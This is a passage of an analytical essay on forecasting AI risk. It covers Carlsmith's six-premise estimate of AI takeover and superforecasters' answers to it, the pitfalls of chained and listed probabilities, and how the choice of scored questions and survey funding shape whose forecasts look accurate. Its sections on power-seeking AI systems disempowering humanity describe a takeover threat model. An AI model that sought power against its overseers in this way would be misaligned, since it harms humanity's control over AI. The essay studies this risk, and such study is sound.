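The previous wave used scenarios for some of its questions about catastrophes and other harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this made it possible to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because worlds with rapid progress would differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. For example, AI companies would find it easier to make rapid progress if the great powers stayed at peace,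 and peace would itself make a catastrophe less likely. The difference between the forecasts for rapid and slow progress would then understate the danger that rapid progress adds.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the path to it into steps, estimating the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, for the risk that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

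The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares their medians with his own estimates.

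| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
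| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He also stressed that the result was unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high estimates for each premise, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that guess to more than 10%.

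The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. A survey that asked only whether people will build dangerous systems would have made the superforecasters look more pessimistic than Carlsmith. If the survey had instead begun by asking whether such systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage, they would have looked almost completely unconcerned.

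Unlike the other premises, the last is largely a question of ethics in Carlsmith's view, because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5% without any change in what they expected to happen.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which excludes any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. Someone could therefore quote the same group as putting the danger at 0.2%, 2.4% or 6%, depending on which deadline and event they choose and whether they state the condition.

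### Whether long chains lower the estimate

Critics of arguments like this one say that multiplying many cautious estimates makes the final probability too low, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people dislike giving probabilities close to 100%. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95% and a cautious forecaster gives each 85%, the product is 38% instead of 74%. With twelve such steps it is 14% instead of 54%, so the organiser can lower the answer by splitting the scenario into more steps.

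People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later one. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and disaster requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Estimated separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so a careful forecaster would raise the second step to 82% and the third, given the first two, to 89%.

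A third problem is that the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to do so. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk of a takeover by power-seeking AI. It also leaves out other AI disasters, such as people using obedient systems to do terrible things.

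Carlsmith discusses all three problems and replies that using fewer steps has its own dangers. Someone who estimates the probability of catastrophe directly may overlook how many things have to go wrong first, and some events do require many conditions. He also rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

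The superforecasters' answers are a slightly better test. Good Judgment asked them whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the catastrophe directly. As a group, they put the chance that all six premises were true at 1%, five times the product of their medians. Critics of long chains would predict this gap, but the product of medians from separate questions may not match the group's overall estimate even if every forecaster is consistent, as with the three panel members above. Randomly assigning forecasters to versions with one, three or six premises would be more informative.

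Some reviewers of the report argued that avoiding catastrophe may also take a series of successes. If humanity had to get six things right and each had an 85% chance, it would survive only 38% of the time. Carlsmith did reword his premises positively, so that the conclusion became a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But in that version, humanity is still safe if any one of the premises for disaster fails, so the rewording doesn't address the reviewers' question of whether one such failure is enough.

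### Whether lists of disasters raise it

Asking about many separate routes to disaster can push estimates too high. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If a forecaster finds 0.1% too extreme and writes 1% for each, the total rises to about 18%. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes a chain of necessary steps look too unlikely. According to support theory, naming the routes may also make them seem more likely by bringing them to mind.

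In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament similarly recalled being asked when about 60 different things would cause extinction, and having to reword the same general scepticism repeatedly. To the participant, the questions seemed to encourage concern without justifying it, and the exercise "felt a bit like a push poll", a survey designed to change people's minds.

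This is the memory of one participant, who admitted to having been sceptical of such tournaments beforehand. The tournament had 59 questions, and many of them weren't about extinction. The median superforecaster finished with only a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, so any pressure to worry can't have been overwhelming. It could still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the superforecasters would have answered a single question about extinction. A list can also correct an oversight by reminding people of dangers they would have taken seriously had they thought of them.

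### The pilot study on faster AI progress

In a 2025 pilot study of a shorter chain, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI systems that can do AI research would greatly speed up progress, and whether such a speed-up would transform society.

They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would mean progress at three times the earlier pace.

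The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming that AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected that by 2027. When participants assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

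METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on the month-long projects "resolves most of their disagreement" about acceleration. This seems true only if AI succeeds. Suppose each group's medians were the forecasts of one consistent person, and both people gave success a 25% chance. For the superforecaster's overall forecast to be 8%, their forecast after a failure would have to be (8% − 0.25 × 18%) / 0.75 = 4.7%. The same calculation gives 19.8% for the expert. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5 after a success but grow to about 15 after a failure. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap would stay at 12 points.

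The groups disagreed much more about what would happen to society. They considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and an event as disastrous as COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart.

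Part of this disagreement may come from the condition. The experts' written reasons show that they generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it did. So the two groups had different scenarios in mind when they answered, even though METR and the institute had taken care with the definition.

The numbers are also fragile because there were only eight experts. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person's change of mind can move it noticeably. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts had experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general. METR calls the results suggestive and wants to understand the disagreement about society better before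 running a larger survey.

A larger survey could state whether the faster progress includes AGI, so that participants all assume the same thing. But the answers would then apply only to that scenario. Carlsmith faced the same choice with his premises. He thought more precise wording would make disagreements easier to identify, but too much precision could exclude scenarios that ought to count.

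## How the choice of scored questions decides who looks accurate

When experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk, a natural way to decide whose view of long-run risk deserves more weight is to check which group has been right about AI so far. The reasoning is that a group that did well on questions that have settled has shown good judgment. Readers have little else to go on, because existential risk is, as Karger and colleagues put it, a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

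This reasoning assumes that the settled questions tested each group's judgment fairly, and that good judgment about benchmarks or company revenue carries over to forecasts about extinction. Whether these assumptions hold depends on which questions the organisers asked and which have settled.

### Two groups that swap places

Suppose two groups forecast 20 events, each of which would mean rapid change. The bold group gives every event an 80% chance, and the cautious group gives every event a 30% chance. Four in five of the events about what AI can do happen, but only one in five of the events about AI's effects on society do. The table shows each group's Brier score, where lower is better.

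| Scored questions | Bold group | Cautious group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on capabilities | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 15 on capabilities, 5 on society | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 on capabilities, 15 on society | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 20 on society | 0.52 | 0.17 |

In the second row, 13 of the 20 events happen, so the bold group averages (13 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.25. In the third row, only 7 events happen, and the cautious group scores better.

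Neither group distinguishes the events that will happen from those that won't, since each gives the same answer to every question. The bold group scores better whenever more than 55% of the scored events happen, because 55% is halfway between its answer of 80% and the other group's 30%. Asking 2,000 questions in the same proportions would make the ranking more certain, but no better as a guide to anything beyond those questions.

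### The settled questions of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a similar case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by 2025, which were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. (The total presumably counts the parts and deadlines of the 59 original questions separately.)

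Participants badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
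| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes are related, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have underestimated all four probabilities. But however closely the results were linked, four events can't be more likely to happen together than the least likely of them is alone, so the superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening.

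Both groups underestimated progress on these AI questions but overestimated it in green technology, where the experts' errors were larger. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they look more accurate on these AI questions and less accurate on green technology.

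Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of AI benchmarks. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

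The tournament aimed in part to find out whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about long-run risk. So far they don't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero and not significant, so neither the worried nor the unworried participants can claim a better overall record. A weak link could have gone unnoticed, because with at most 169 participants chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy score could also hide a link that exists only for AI, because it combines questions about AI benchmarks with questions about unrelated topics such as hydrogen prices.

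More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which domain experts gave a 9% chance.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked a very different group to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and that three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

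Five of the 11 questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Four were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one was about revenue and one was about public concern. The table leaves out the four on risk levels, which asked for probabilities.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
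| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

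Someone who scored only the benchmark forecasts would conclude that these forecasters understood AI progress well. Scoring only the revenue forecasts would make them look like sceptics who underrated the technology, and scoring only the forecasts of public concern would make it look as if they expected everyone else to become as worried about AI as they were.

Even the benchmark results don't depend on capabilities alone. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. For revenue, the survey gave a starting figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so with the correct figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

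How accurate a forecast looks also depends on whether error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The forecast for public concern missed by about 1.4 percentage points, much less than the 7-point miss on SWE-bench Verified. But it was more than three times the actual figure, the largest miss in the table by ratio.

The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk level would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40%, but the organisers couldn't settle it because OpenAI dropped the category. If they had counted that as "no increase", the average would have been 0.23, slightly better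 than 0.25. With so few questions, a company's decision to reorganise its safety policy can determine whether a group appears to have any skill.

The AI Futures Project helped create the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the scores give little reason to prefer the earlier date.

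One explanation is that people can make similar forecasts about benchmarks but disagree about what the results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil could expect benchmark progress as fast as Lifland does if he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle their dispute.

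### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

The LEAP panel started three years after the tournament, when chatbots' abilities were widely known, but its members still underestimated AI in several cases. In November and December 2025 they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question must therefore resolve at 33% or higher, more than double the median forecast.

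The miss looks less dramatic as a count of problems. A reader pointed out under the announcement that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the forecast of 14% meant about two. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

FrontierMath is larger, and the gap is harder to dismiss. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected at least 90% by then. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to panel member Benjamin Todd's review of several groups' forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

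The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December. Todd, who had predicted 6 hours, wrote in October that his forecast seemed on track, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low as well.

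### The Millennium Prize question

A forecaster can be wrong about AI and still score well, depending on the resolution criteria. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and people had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

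AI progress in mathematics came much sooner than most of the AI researchers surveyed had expected. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem of the kind described below in about 2054, according to Todd. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

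Neither proof is enough yet to settle LEAP's question as "yes". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in early 2027, the Clay Institute could recognize it in early 2029 at the earliest.

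The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", and the answer for 2030 is uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, more than seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay would make the 2030 answer "no" as well. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to interpret or change the rules, so forecasters are partly predicting the institute's decisions.

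If people and AI shared the work on a proof, five mathematicians who specialise in the field must also agree that AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 a 2% chance, partly because he knew it would help his Brier score. If the answer is "no", he will score 0.0004, while someone who correctly foresaw a proof in 2026 but overlooked the rule and answered 60% will score 0.36. Todd describes his own 7% for December 2027 as "woefully off", which is fair as a judgment of how well he foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, but it will probably score a nearly perfect 0.005 on LEAP's question.

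The rule also makes the 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. Many people who gave low forecasts said the two-year wait made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Others doubted that AI could do creative mathematics at all. The second group turned out to be wrong, but both groups' answers will earn the same score.

A Metaculus (2024) question requires an AI system to solve a Millennium problem "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, but unlike LEAP's, it doesn't require a two-year wait or the Clay Institute's approval. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters gave such a proof a 26.5% chance before 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof could satisfy Metaculus's rules years before it satisfies LEAP's, though someone could argue that agents working under OpenAI's direction weren't operating independently.

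### Company leaders' forecasts

According to Todd's review of the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Much of Todd's evidence is about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion, which seems to cover more companies, may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A review that gave those topics as much space as benchmarks would have made the cautious groups look more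 accurate.

A different selection makes the company leaders look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had judged five and found that only one, a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses were predictions for 2025 by the heads of AI companies: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce.

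Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a high failure rate is unsurprising, and five predictions are too few for a reliable percentage. The two reviews also treat lateness differently. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as wrong in the ledger, whereas Todd would call it a little too optimistic. A government deciding whether to prepare for a technology would probably find Todd's method more useful, but an investor with a fixed deadline might prefer the ledger's.

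### From capabilities to harm

The evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities is strong. Superforecasters, experts and AI researchers all did so, on questions from different organisers in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The main exception is AI Digest's respondents, who already expected very fast progress. The way organisers choose benchmarks may be part of the reason. They prefer tests on which AI still scores badly, and companies then work hard to raise those scores, so AI could improve faster on these tests than it does in general. That can't explain why forecasters underestimated AI on the Millennium problems, which mathematicians chose in 2000 for reasons unrelated to AI.

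We can learn much less about harm from these results. Even AI Digest's questions on risk were about what OpenAI thought its models could do, and none covered how much damage anyone had done with them. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well have a good record on capabilities but a weaker one on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents, but he overestimated some of the harm. He expected a big surge in AI propaganda and thought AI would shift people's political views, and he now says he was largely wrong about both.

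Forecasters can also err in the other direction. AI Digest's respondents thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons, because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. This was a mistake about capabilities, but it clearly bears on a possible catastrophe.

Suppose a reader starts with equal trust in the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, then reweights the two groups in proportion to the probability each gave the olympiad result. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the experts now get 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%. This raises the weighted average of their extinction forecasts, which were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, from 1.7% to 2.4%. The reweighting assumes that the group that was less wrong about a mathematics contest is also less wrong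 about the risk of extinction from AI.

The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six premises suggest that their mistakes about capabilities had only a small direct effect on their estimate of the risk. If they had given the first premise, about building dangerously capable systems, 100% instead of 80%, the product of their answers would have risen only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their answers to the later premises, about damage and disempowerment, kept the product low, and no benchmark tests those premises. However, fast progress could also affect the later steps by leaving people less time to learn how to control AI. A superforecaster who accepts that argument should raise their estimate by more than this calculation suggests.

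Some AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans, but Alexander says researchers still need to learn how that success declines on less traditional kinds of question. They face the same problem with human forecasters.

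## Who writes, funds and reviews the questions

The organisers of forecasting surveys and the foundations that fund them usually have opinions about AI. Some critics say that organisers and funders who worry about extinction have built that worry into their questions. Others say that a preference for questions with quick, clear answers leaves out the worst dangers. The projects' documents contain a good deal about who chose the questions, but much less about whether other people's questions would have produced different results.

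### How the main projects choose questions

Grace and colleagues reused most of the 2016 questions in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The fixed-years version of the question about high-level machine intelligence had mistakenly used 40 years instead of the usual 50, and they kept the error for consistency. Reusing questions also preserves the original choice of topics.

The team wrote the new questions itself and refined them over several rounds of interviews with graduate students, AI researchers and others. It published the full questionnaire, the anonymised answers and a list of changes since the previous round. Neither the paper's description of its methods nor AI Impacts' page on the survey lists the questions the team considered and dropped. Nobody resolves the survey's questions, so it needs no procedure for disputed outcomes.

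Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. The paper's acknowledgments list dozens of people who helped. They include Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote his report on power-seeking AI at Open Philanthropy, and Baobao Zhang, who led the 2019 survey in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The paper doesn't describe what any of them did, so readers can't tell from the list who influenced the questions.

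The Forecasting Research Institute has tried letting outsiders propose questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters forecast the answers. An appendix contains all 75, including those that turned out to be of little use. Open Philanthropy funded this project too. McCaslin and colleagues thank Benjamin Tereick for comments and research suggestions, and he later recommended a large grant to the institute.

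For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute writes the questions but accepts suggestions through an online form. It has also asked panel members open questions, such as what AI's main cognitive limitations are, and turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. Murphy and colleagues print the survey questions in an appendix of more than 30 pages. Some questions specify who will judge the outcome, such as the panel itself for the three scenarios and the Clay Mathematics Institute for the Millennium problems.

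Metaculus spreads the work more widely by letting users as well as staff write questions. Users also choose which questions to forecast, and outsiders are more likely to notice and quote the ones that attract many forecasts.

The AI Futures Project helped AI Digest create its survey for 2025. According to Epoch AI, the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research, its abilities surge, and people hand power to AI systems. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the groups that created the survey also helped interpret the answers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, commented on the analysis.

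The organisers of that survey changed some of the background figures several weeks after it opened. This is probably why some respondents started from a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI's o3 model had already reached about 72%. The organisers published their reasons for each resolution, but one result in the analysis still changed. Epoch AI first gave the year's best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the distance from the median forecast of 60%.

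Outside reviewers have examined some of this work, but mostly after respondents had answered, when reviewers could still find faults in the questions but couldn't change what respondents read. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), a review of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, is dated 21 months after the tournament ended. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 survey two years after respondents completed it. Grace points out that the same journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had seen most of the questions before the 2023 round.

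A university ethics committee approved the 2023 survey, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance. Ethics committees protect participants, and registration makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Neither step tests whether the topics give a fair picture of AI.

### The charge that funders' worries shape the questions

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American reported that some researchers suspected that this connection influenced AI Impacts' survey questions about extinction.

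Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focused on how much to worry instead of carefully analysing the risks. He thought almost any result from the questions that required respondents to assume HLMI could support an alarming conclusion. He has a point about extinction, since even a 1% chance of it is frightening, but the same is true of any question about extinction, whoever funds it.

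Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and said that such vague ideas distract from urgent existing problems. A more specific question might not have produced lower estimates, since the version that named loss of control as the cause had the higher median, although loss of control is not a detailed mechanism either.

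Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies effective altruists' campaigns about AI safety, told the magazine that people were reconsidering whether to let the movement set the agenda for AI. This complaint is about which subjects get attention, and it could be justified even if every survey question were perfectly worded.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds to the suspicion that the team slanted its questions for money. She says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing one bias only to introduce another. Her answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address the simpler possibility that funders choose researchers who already want to ask about extinction. If such surveys are easy to fund, there will be more of them, even if everyone involved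 is honest.

Grace told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that AI Impacts' staff disagreed with one another more than people assume.

The 2023 questionnaire included questions that could produce reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Some respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI could be dangerous because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Others were asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".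 A team that wanted only frightening results would have had little reason to include that second question.

On a broader question, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". The questions differ, but the similar results suggest that AI Impacts had not simply surveyed an unusually pessimistic group. For the AI Impacts survey, the headline "most AI researchers expect good outcomes" would have been as accurate as the one about a 5% chance of extinction.

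The funders' interest in existential risk is well documented, and the organisers' interest clearly affected what they asked, but nobody has shown that the organisers' interest raised the 5% median. To find out, a team without those connections would have to write its own question about extinction and ask it of a random half of the same researchers. The 2019 survey found a lower median, but it isn't a substitute for this test because it used almost the same wording as the 2016 Expert Survey, and Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both.

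### Grace's other replies

Grace's FAQ gives several more reasons to trust the survey. Most are useful evidence about who responded, but not about whether the questions were suggestive. The invitation was vague, which made it hard for people to sign up in order to warn about extinction. People who opened the survey could see only its first three pages without answering anything, and extinction came up on the third. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of two organisations known for work on existential risk, and saw no clear difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

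The 5% median among people who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also concerns recruitment. It could even count against the question, because someone who can't remember thinking about a subject may be especially likely to be influenced by the wording. But respondents who had thought about those impacts a lot gave a median of 9%. If the wording were making people with no settled opinion worry, we might expect well-informed respondents to give lower numbers, although some of them had probably studied the subject because it worried them.

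In think-aloud testing of the questions, test respondents explained what they thought each one meant and how they arrived at an answer, which helped the team find and rewrite confusing wording. This testing can miss problems. One question asked how much less progress AI would have made if inputs such as funding had been halved, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings. Someone can also understand a question about extinction perfectly and still think the survey should have asked about something else.

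Randomly assigning forecasters different versions of a question is the strongest reply to criticism of the questions, because it measures the effect of wording directly. But it tests only the versions the team thought of.

Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. This is another partial answer to Grace's critics, because it shows that the team didn't ignore the harms they care about. These respondents could also add a risk of their own, and only 115 of 1,345 did. That is weak evidence that the list was complete, since people tend to accept the options in front of them. A stronger criticism is that the team asked for probabilities of extinction but only levels of concern about everyday harms, and probabilities are easier to turn into headlines.

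### Sceptics who leave

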